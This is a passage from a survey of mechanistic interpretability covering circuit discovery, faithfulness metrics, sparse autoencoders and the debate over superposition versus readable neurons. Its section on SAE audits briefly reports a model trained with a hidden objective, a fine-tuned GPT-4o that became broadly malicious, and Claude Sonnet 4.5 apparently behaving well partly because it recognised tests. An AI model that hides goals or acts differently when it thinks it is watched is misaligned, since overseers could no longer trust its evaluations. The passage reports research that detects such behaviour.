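Each role needed its own evidence. A name mover, for example, should copy whatever name it attends to. When Wang and colleagues passed names through the $W_{OV}$ matrices of the three name movers, the same name was among the top five output tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The induction heads were a surprise. They usually predict the next word, but here they pass on the position of the first "John", so a head's usual job is an unreliable guide to what it does in a particular task.

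Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole. To switch off a head, they replaced its activation with the head's average activation over similar sentences that used three unrelated names. This kept the grammar but removed the information about which name was repeated. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $M$ the full model, and $C$ the circuit run with everything outside it switched off.

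*Faithfulness* requires $|F(M) - F(C)|$ to be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference.

*Completeness* tests whether a circuit leaves out a backup route. If a model has two routes to the answer and either is enough, a circuit with only one of them passes the faithfulness test. But removing that route from both the circuit and the model breaks only the circuit. So $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit. It was small for random sets and for whole groups of heads, but a search for the worst sets found differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference.

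*Minimality* requires that for each head $v$, there is a set $K$ of other heads such that removing both $v$ and $K$ gives a different result from removing $K$ alone. Every head passed, though removing some of them changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

The completeness failure is serious, since a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full one. But the explanation led to a correct prediction that didn't depend on these scores. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence about Mary's good day, the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. They admitted that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

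### Automating the search

Five researchers produced this account of how a small model handles one kind of sentence. They skipped some checks for lack of time and left the MLPs unexplained. If each behaviour takes this much work, nobody could analyse the behaviours of a large model by hand.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the repetitive part with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs and whose edges are the connections between them. The researcher supplies clean prompts, corrupted prompts and a threshold $\tau$. The algorithm then prunes the graph:

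1. Start at the output and take one incoming edge.
2. Replace what passes along that edge with its value from the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far the pruned graph's predictions are from the full model's, using the *KL divergence*, $\sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$, where $p$ and $q$ are the two sets of probabilities for the next token $t$.
4. If the divergence grew by less than $\tau$, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
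5. Go on to the next edge, and work back through the graph to the input.

With $\tau = 0.02$, for example, the method removes an edge if doing so raises the divergence from 0.10 to 0.11, but keeps it if the divergence would rise to 0.25. A larger threshold gives a smaller and less accurate circuit.

Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. The algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. It did worse elsewhere, tending to miss the negative name movers, and its results depended heavily on the settings. It finds only which parts are connected, so someone still has to work out what those parts do.

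Heads and neurons may also be the wrong units, since a variable can lie along a direction that mixes many of them. *Distributed alignment search*, from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), therefore learns a rotation $R$ of the activations and swaps only some of the rotated coordinates:

$$\tilde{h} = R^\top\big[(1 - m) \odot R\,h_{\text{base}} + m \odot R\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

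Here $m$ is 1 for the swapped coordinates and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ until swaps have the effect a proposed algorithm predicts. The method perfectly matched a network's activations to a variable for whether two things are equal. It also found a perfect match for a variable for whether one word's meaning includes another's, but the matched representation turned out to be one that could be split into representations of the individual words. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to learn how many coordinates a variable needs, and applied it to the language model Alpaca.

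### A faithfulness score depends on the test

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested Wang and colleagues' circuit, which originally scored 87%, with small, reasonable changes to the method.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Switch off connections instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% in the version closest to the original hypothesis |
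| Use activations from single sentences instead of averages | Lower |
| Switch off heads at every token position | Lower |
| Average the percentages for each sentence instead of taking a percentage of the averages | Much higher |

A score above 100% means that the circuit gives the right name a larger margin than the whole model does. This can happen when the circuit leaves out components that reduce that margin. If a model's heads contribute $+5$ and $-2$, a circuit that captures only $+3$ of the positive contribution and none of the negative one still scores 100%. The scores also varied widely between sentences, so the circuit matched the model on average but not in many individual cases.

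Miller and colleagues responded by asking researchers to define the task more precisely. Replacing an attention head's output with zeros removes everything the head does, including any role in predicting that the next word should be a name. Replacing the output with its average over sentences about people preserves that role, so the circuit has to explain only *which* name comes next. Researchers can legitimately study either task, but the two tasks have different circuits.

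This also explained one of ACDC's apparent failures. In a tiny transformer with a known algorithm, Conmy and colleagues had counted an edge as part of the correct circuit because it carries information about token positions. But the positions are the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, so replacing one with the other changes nothing. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement both to define the correct circuit and to search for it, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered it perfectly.

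### Networks that repair themselves

When Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes such self-repair with a toy model. A component $x$ normally equals the input $u$, and the network outputs $x$ plus the contribution of a backup. The backup contributes nothing when $x$ equals $u$, and adds $u$ otherwise.

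With $u = 1$, the intact network outputs $1 + 0 = 1$. With $x$ forced to zero, the network outputs $0 + 1 = 1$. Someone who compares only the outputs would conclude that $x$ contributes nothing, even though it supplies the entire output of the intact network.

Heimersheim and Nanda reply that the repair is usually partial. If backup heads replace 70% of a component's contribution, the remaining 30% is still large enough to notice. But the drop for the name movers was only 5%, so the remaining effect is not always that large.

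### Patches that mislead

Being able to patch any direction creates another problem, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) analyses. Suppose a layer has two units. The first is $+1$ for Rome and $-1$ for Paris, but it has no effect on later parts of the network. The second is always 0 on ordinary text, but changing it would affect those parts. The activations are $(1, 0)$ for Rome and $(-1, 0)$ for Paris.

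Patching along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ from the Rome run into the Paris run adds $(1, 1)$ to $(-1, 0)$, which gives $(0, 1)$. This activates the second unit, so the output can change to "Rome". That result would wrongly suggest that the network stores the city along the diagonal, because the network never uses the first unit and the second unit never encodes the city.

This matters most for methods like distributed alignment search, because they look for whichever direction makes the patch work. Researchers may be able to detect the illusion by checking whether patched activations still look like normal ones, since the patch pushes the second unit to a value it never has on ordinary text. They were still working on this problem in late 2025, in papers such as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025).

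*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that locating a fact in a model is also a poor guide to where best to edit it. In 2022, Meng and colleagues had used a form of patching to locate facts in GPT models and then edited them. Many researchers took the successful edits as confirmation that the locations were right. But a successful edit doesn't show that the chosen place was necessary, or that no other place would have worked better.

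The edge network described earlier illustrates why. Its hidden units compute the contrast, but setting the output neuron's weights to zero makes the network report no edges, even though the contrast isn't computed there. Patching may still correctly show where information flows, but the finding weakens one of the more practical reasons for wanting to know, which is to choose where to edit.

### Circuits in 2025 and 2026

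Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, still call circuit discovery the leading task of *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to translate a network's computations into algorithms people can understand. Much of the newer work builds circuits from learned features instead of heads, in diagrams called attribution graphs. Patching has become standard enough that *PatchLens* (2026) adapts it for people outside the field.

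Researchers still use the name-picking circuit as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for instance, looks for signs in GPT-2 small's activations that the model will get the name wrong. Researchers now also use AI agents to find circuits, and because this one is so well known, an agent that reports finding it may just be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main groups of heads but credits the work to the wrong organisation.

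A different approach is to train networks whose circuits are easier to find. Hinton had shrunk every weight slightly to make a network readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

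The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could do it while every other part was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ("dense") models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the parts were necessary as well as sufficient.

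The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. If this explanation is right, the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one, because two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger support for the explanation than a faithfulness score, because the researchers derived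 the failure from the circuit before they observed it.

Explaining three circuits by hand took about one researcher-day each, and these three were chosen because they looked simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) moves from circuits to individual weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights make sense on their own, which isn't true of dense models.

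Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable dense models. They therefore also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quote-type signal in a sparse model and used the bridges to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

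Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow set of important cases, such as deception or goal-seeking, which would take far fewer resources than explaining a whole model. The circuits they explained by hand dealt with quotation marks, brackets and the types of variables.

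## Sparse dictionaries: their rise, the evidence against them, and the dispute over their premise

Wang and colleagues explained how attention heads in GPT-2 choose a name, but not what the MLPs do. An MLP's natural parts are its neurons, and by 2020 many researchers thought most neurons were too polysemantic to explain one at a time. A hypothesis about why neurons mix unrelated concepts led them to the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a tool for separating those concepts. Much of the field worked on SAEs in 2024. By late 2026, researchers were arguing about whether most neurons mixed concepts in the way the hypothesis described.

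### Three features in two dimensions

The hypothesis was *superposition*: features outnumber neurons, so their directions overlap. Suppose a network has two neurons and needs to store three features. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad w_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad w_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

If only the first feature is present, the activation is $(1, 0)$. To read the features back, the network multiplies the activation by each direction, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative numbers are *interference* from the overlap. A function that sets negative numbers to zero then leaves $(1, 0, 0)$, so two neurons have represented three features without error.

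This fails when features occur together. If the first two are both present, the activation is $(0.5, 0.87)$ and the network reads back $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, so each feature appears at half strength. This matters less when features are rare. If each is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only 0.7% of inputs, compared with 50% if each is present in half of all inputs.

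Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to see whether they would find such arrangements on their own. Each network squeezes a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and tries to recover it:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b), \qquad L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Here ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, column $i$ of $W$ is the direction for feature $i$, and $I_i$ is that feature's importance. Each feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

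With two dimensions for five features that were never zero, the network stored the two most important features and ignored the rest. When the features were zero more often, it stored more of them, and five equally important features formed the corners of a pentagon. Without the ReLU, superposition never helped. With two features and one dimension, the network switched abruptly from ignoring a feature to storing it in superposition.

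Elhage and colleagues also measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{W_i \cdot W_i}{\sum_j (u_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $u_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. For the triangle above, the formula gives $1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3$. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at fractions such as 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, which correspond to opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra.

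So superposition can happen, and these networks used it whenever it reduced their error. But Elhage and colleagues had generated the rare, independent features themselves, and they wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that polysemantic neurons can also have other causes. For example, in a layer with two neurons, features along $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$ are perpendicular, so they don't interfere, yet both neurons respond to both features. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed superposition among the field's hypotheses.

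### Encoding and decoding one activation

An SAE tries to undo the crowding. It is a small second network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e (h - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

The list $f$ has many more numbers than $h$, and nearly all of them should be zero. Each column of $W_d$ is one dictionary entry, a direction of length 1. Training minimises

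$$L = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where the first term penalises inaccurate copies and the second penalises the total strength of the entries used, which pushes most of them to zero.

Suppose the dictionary is the triangle from the last example, $W_e$ is the transpose of $W_d$, $b_d$ is zero, every entry of $b_e$ is −0.1 and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The activation $h = (1, 0.1)$ goes through as follows:

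1. Multiply it by the three directions, which gives 1, −0.41 and −0.59.
2. Add the offset of −0.1 and set negative results to zero, which gives $f = (0.9, 0, 0)$.
3. Decode: $\hat{h} = 0.9 \times (1, 0) = (0.9, 0)$.
4. Compute the loss, $0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.11$.

A researcher then collects the texts on which the first entry is most active and, if they have something in common, names the entry after it. Adding a multiple of the entry's direction to the activations may also steer the model towards that topic.

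The copy has lost the 0.1 in the second coordinate, and the entry's strength is 0.9 rather than 1. The penalty favors this second error because it grows with the entry's strength. Later variants don't penalize strength. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest entries, and a JumpReLU SAE sets entries below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

The loss does not guarantee a unique dictionary. If two entries point in the same direction, strengths of 0.6 and 0.3 give the same loss as a single strength of 0.9. A concept may therefore occupy one entry in one dictionary and several in another, with an equally good score.

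### Sparse coding before language models

Sparse dictionary learning is much older than its use on transformers. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned a dictionary for small patches of natural photographs, so that a few entries could rebuild each patch. The entries turned out to be short, oriented edges, similar to the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to. K-SVD, an algorithm from 2006, learns a dictionary by alternating between finding a few entries that fit each signal and adjusting the entries to better fit the signals that use them.

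K-SVD has to search for the right dictionary entries for every new signal. A sparse autoencoder replaces that search with one pass through an encoder, as in the notes Andrew Ng wrote for a Stanford course in 2011. Ng added a penalty that kept each hidden unit's average activation close to a small target. In 2017, Subramanian and colleagues adapted the method to word embeddings and called it SPINE. Like later researchers working on language models, they wanted to turn unreadable vectors into longer, sparser ones that people could interpret.

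Superposition gave researchers a new reason to use sparse autoencoders, and larger computers let them apply the method to much bigger models.

### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

Two papers in autumn 2023 brought SAEs to wide attention. Cunningham and colleagues applied them to small open language models. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, and mainly analysed a dictionary of 4,096 entries. A human rater scored how well a hypothesis explained each neuron or entry, on a scale up to 14. The median dictionary entry scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater couldn't form a hypothesis.

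The dictionaries grew quickly. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained one with 34 million entries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. About 65% of them never became active, leaving roughly 12 million. One entry responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers set its activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Other entries responded to flattery, deception and errors in code. In June, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a TopK dictionary with 16 million entries on GPT-4.

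Few people outside large companies could afford such work, so Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope that summer, a set of more than 400 SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. Training them took over 20% of the computation used for GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. At typical cloud prices, the training alone would cost $200,000 to $350,000. *Understanding and steering Llama 3*, by Goodfire, a start-up that sold interpretability tools, called SAEs the most successful class of "interpreter models" so far.

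### Tracing "Dallas" to "Austin"

An SAE describes what is in an activation but not how an MLP computed it. A *transcoder* has almost the same form, but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h' + b_e), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(h') \approx W_d f + b_d$$

A researcher can then run the transcoder in place of the MLP. Because the residual stream simply adds up what each layer contributes, it becomes easy to work out how much one entry influences another. Leaving out a rescaling step, if entry $s$ in an early layer writes along $d_s$ and entry $t$ in a later layer reads along $e_t$, the direct influence at the same token is

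$$a_{s \to t} = f_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

If $f_s = 2$ and $d_s \cdot e_t = 0.4$, entry $s$ adds 0.8 to the input of entry $t$. Influence between tokens passes through attention, and researchers keep the attention patterns fixed at their values from the original run. An *attribution graph* is a diagram of all the large influences for one prompt.

Anthropic published such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The main path to "Austin" had three steps:

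1. Entries for Dallas activated entries for Texas.
2. Entries for the word "capital" activated others that promote naming a capital city.
3. The Texas entries and the capital-naming entries together activated entries that promote the word "Austin".

A weaker path also led directly from Dallas to Austin. To test the main path, the researchers replaced the Texas entries with California entries taken from another prompt, and the model output "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model had computed the state as an intermediate step.

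The graph still describes a substitute for the model. With transcoders in place of the MLPs, the substitute predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time. The researchers therefore added a correction to every graph for what the transcoders missed, but nobody could interpret these corrections. The researchers reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

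### What the copy leaves out

The missing part is a serious problem for SAEs as well. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that replacing the activations at a single layer with an SAE's copy usually makes the model about as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Building circuits from SAE entries requires inserting copies at several layers, which may do more damage.

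Papers had made the loss in performance look small by reporting it on a linear scale. Bushnaq pointed out that an increase in a model's prediction error from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than an increase from 4.5 to 5.0. Neel Nanda replied that converting such increases into training compute is hard to do well, and guessed that SAEs could be useful even if they reconstruct the model's activations poorly.

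The entries were also less dependable than their names suggested. An entry for "words that begin with S" may not activate on "short" because a more specific entry for that word covers it. This is called *feature absorption*. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same activations of Llama 3 8B from different random starting weights, and found that they shared only about 30% of their entries. The starting weights should matter much less if the dictionary listed the model's own features.

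Researchers then trained SAEs on networks with random weights, a test that some saliency maps had failed. Heap and colleagues (2025) found that an automated scoring method rated dictionary entries from random transformers about as interpretable as those from trained ones. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare such results to a brain scan of a dead salmon that appeared to show responses to human emotions. They say that feature attribution, probing and causal analysis can also give plausible explanations of random networks.

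A random network has some real structure because it preserves part of the structure of text. An entry that responds to one particular word will look interpretable whether the network is trained or random. The result therefore shows that an interpretability score alone is no evidence that an entry reflects something the model learned, but it doesn't show that SAE entries are meaningless.

*Sanity checks for sparse autoencoders*, cited in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), randomised the SAE instead of the model. Dictionaries with partly random components scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and came equally close at probing and at editing the model's behaviour. On artificial data with known features, trained SAEs accounted for 71% of the variation but recovered only 9% of the features, so accurate reconstruction is weak evidence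 that a dictionary has found the right features.

### Simple methods win in 2025

AxBench, a set of tests from January 2025 by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compared SAEs with simpler tools on Gemma 2. The first task was to detect a concept in text. The second was to steer the model into using that concept while it still followed instructions and wrote fluently. Another language model graded the steered output from 0 to 2.

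| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | – | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE entry chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

SAEs had one disadvantage in the comparison. The simpler detector had labelled examples, while each SAE entry had only its automatic label, which may have been wrong. When the researchers used labelled examples to pick the entry, detection improved to about 0.9. But anyone who has labelled examples can also train a probe, which takes much less compute than training an SAE.

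In March 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported a test closer to practical use: detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised in ways absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes did almost perfectly. Probes restricted to a few SAE entries fitted the training data well but generalised worse to the disguised requests. The team had hoped for the opposite, because a probe built on real concepts should have been less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. The team announced that it would give SAEs lower priority, and many other researchers turned away from them around the same time.

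### The case for keeping SAEs

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov responded to the steering result in 2025 by arguing that people had been choosing the wrong SAE entries. An entry that becomes active when a concept appears in the input may have little effect on the output. Removing entries with weak effects on the output made steering two to three times better, roughly level with methods trained on labelled examples. In 2026, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines* also responded to AxBench. The low score in the table therefore came at least partly from how people selected entries.

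A more fundamental reply is that AxBench and the DeepMind probes tested SAEs on concepts people had already chosen. A probe can't find a concept that nobody has thought of, but an SAE gives researchers a list to search. Researchers have used it this way to audit models:

- In early 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and SAEs were among their tools. The fourth team could only talk to the model. The successful teams could also search the training data, so SAEs deserve only part of the credit.
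- OpenAI researchers studied a GPT-4o model that had become broadly malicious after training on bad advice in a narrow field. They compared SAE entries before and after this training and found one for a "toxic persona" that controlled much of the behaviour.
- Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic looked for entries that had become more active during training. Several responded to fake or suspicious scenarios. Suppressing them made the model misbehave more often in some tests, which suggested that it had behaved well partly because it recognised the tests.

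In each case the researchers used an SAE entry to form a hypothesis and then changed the model's activations or checked its behaviour. A dictionary can be useful for forming such hypotheses even if it misses most concepts and splits others. But an auditor who finds no entry for a hidden goal can't conclude that the model has no such goal.

Researchers have also applied SAEs to other kinds of models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites 2026 work on models of brain recordings and of single cells. According to its title, the single-cell paper found "organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic".

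### Was superposition the wrong diagnosis?

All of these methods are based on the assumption that neurons are a poor unit of analysis. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues tested this assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and found that MLP neurons were as sparse a basis for circuits as SAE entries. Researchers could therefore trace circuits without training a dictionary.

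In October, Cammarata went much further, arguing that he and Olah had misread the circuits that first persuaded many people of superposition. He says the neuron known for responding to both cat faces and car fronts responds to a V shape, which both have. A Chinese press report, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), adds that fox faces and V-shaped jets of water also activate it, while round things move its activation in the opposite direction.

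The second example was a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread over a group of dog neurons. Olah and Cammarata had interpreted this as the network storing the car feature in the dog neurons so that later neurons could retrieve it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. According to 高, the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera symmetrically, and they pass this information to both car and dog detectors.

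Cammarata's alternative explanation is *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and adds related things during training. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A person who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic. But each addition has a reason, unlike in superposition, where the grouping would be arbitrary.

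The two explanations lead to different predictions about a network with too few neurons. If superposition is right, the network should combine unrelated things in the same neuron. Cammarata retrained Inception with one layer cut from 480 neurons to 10, and 高 reports that all ten were readable but broader. For example, one "curves and rings" neuron replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. Cammarata also trained an improved version of Inception in sizes that differed by a factor of 300, and again found broader neurons in the smaller networks.

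This is evidence against superposition in Inception, though a layer that detects curves may be a favourable case. Curves at different angles are easy to merge into a sensible group, but it is less clear how to group thousands of facts about unrelated people, for example.

### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata compares his recent results on language models with those of his 2023 project at OpenAI, which put the readable share at about 1.7%. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, he and his colleagues estimate that roughly 90% of *neuron poles* have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

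| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit counted | A neuron | One sign of a neuron's activation |
| Explanations from | GPT-4 | Newer tools and AI agents |
| Standard | How well an explanation predicts activations | Whether strong activations have one main job |
| Coverage | All 307,200 neurons | Preliminary audits |

In OpenAI's 2023 project, GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron and wrote an explanation. It then used only that explanation to guess the neuron's activation at each word, and the score measured how well the guesses matched the real activations. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. But a low score could mean either that the neuron had no simple explanation or that GPT-4 had explained it badly. OpenAI found that humans wrote better explanations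 than GPT-4, and that GPT-4's scores rose when it revised its explanations against counterexamples.

Even a high score did not guarantee a correct explanation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the explanations GPT-4 was most confident in and found high error rates and little evidence that the neurons affected how the model handled the supposed concept. The low figure therefore reflects weak tools, and stricter tests would have lowered it further.

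The newer figure is also higher because it counts poles, the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation, separately. In many recent models, a neuron multiplies two numbers, $\mathrm{SiLU}(g) \times u$, where SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. With $g = 2$, the first factor is 1.76, so the activation is 5.3 if $u = 3$ and −5.3 if $u = -3$. A neuron that is positive for ships and negative for cheese counts as two clean poles, although someone counting whole neurons might call it polysemantic. If 90% of poles are clean and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both are clean in only 81% of neurons. There is a good argument for counting poles, since the two signs have opposite effects on the model, but people didn't count this way in 2023.

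"One main job" is also a looser standard than predicting activations. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He describes the number as a rough indication. With so many differences, the fifty-fold gap doesn't measure how much more readable neurons have become, or how much better people have got at reading them.

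### How far strong activations go

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives firmer numbers for a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero for each token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

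AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time. Tigges and colleagues also switched neurons off and put simulated activations in their place. For strong activations, the simulations reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neurons off. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

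These tests are much better than judging a neuron by its strongest examples, because they check predictions and effects on the model. But they mostly cover activations in the top or bottom 3%. Random text is also an easy contrast for a neuron with a narrow subject. A description that mentions "Colorado" will separate passages about Colorado from random ones even if the neuron responds to something more specific. People who studied image models had similarly learned what units do at their extremes but could predict little else.

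inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, and counted how many neurons each must keep per token to hold the rise in error to 2.9%. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest one, 21.5% against 37.9%. But it has 36 times as many, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
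|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The original test had also left untouched the expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the share of active neurons kept in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rose from 7.8% to about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens by kind.

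None of this contradicts the claim that single neurons are readable, and inneratom-ai had not yet tested the 90% figure. But if a model uses 286,000 neurons to predict one word, someone who can read every neuron still has to work out which ones matter and how they combine.

Critics also questioned how much the essay had established. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Christopher Potts of Stanford, who had worked on AxBench, called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the leading models work. His percentage is no better defined than Cammarata's, but the two are compatible because naming a model's parts explains only a little of what the whole model does.

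*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a more testable objection. People want interpretability mainly for situations nobody anticipated, so it matters which texts the researchers used. The post proposes testing the neuron descriptions on random patterns that a model must learn from its prompt, gibberish, tokens that make models behave strangely, and prompts designed to defeat safety training.

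### What a neuron adds, and where the crowding may be

Most earlier work focused on which inputs activate a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, instead studied what the neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the Gospel of John the Evangelist, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". Judged by its inputs alone, this neuron would look like a clear case of polysemanticity. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

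Readable neurons are compatible with superposition elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the MLPs, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference and partly because the residual stream needs compression far more. The sizes in Qwen3-32B support the second reason. The model has about 1.6 million MLP neurons, and each adds a multiple of a fixed vector to a stream with 5,120 dimensions. If most of those neurons do distinct jobs, their vectors must overlap a great deal. In that case, Cammarata's evidence would count against using dictionaries on MLP neurons, but much less against using them on the residual stream, where the large dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 were trained.

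Neurons also have the practical advantage of requiring no additional training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used them to steer models about as well as trained methods did, and to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which had also outperformed SAE entries in 2025.

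## Reading activations as words and sentences

To label a neuron or a dictionary entry, someone has to study the texts that activate it and guess what they have in common. But a language model already has a part that turns vectors into words to predict the next token. A *lens* uses that part to turn an activation into a ranked list of words. A *verbaliser* is a second language model that describes the activation in sentences.

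### Borrowing the output layer

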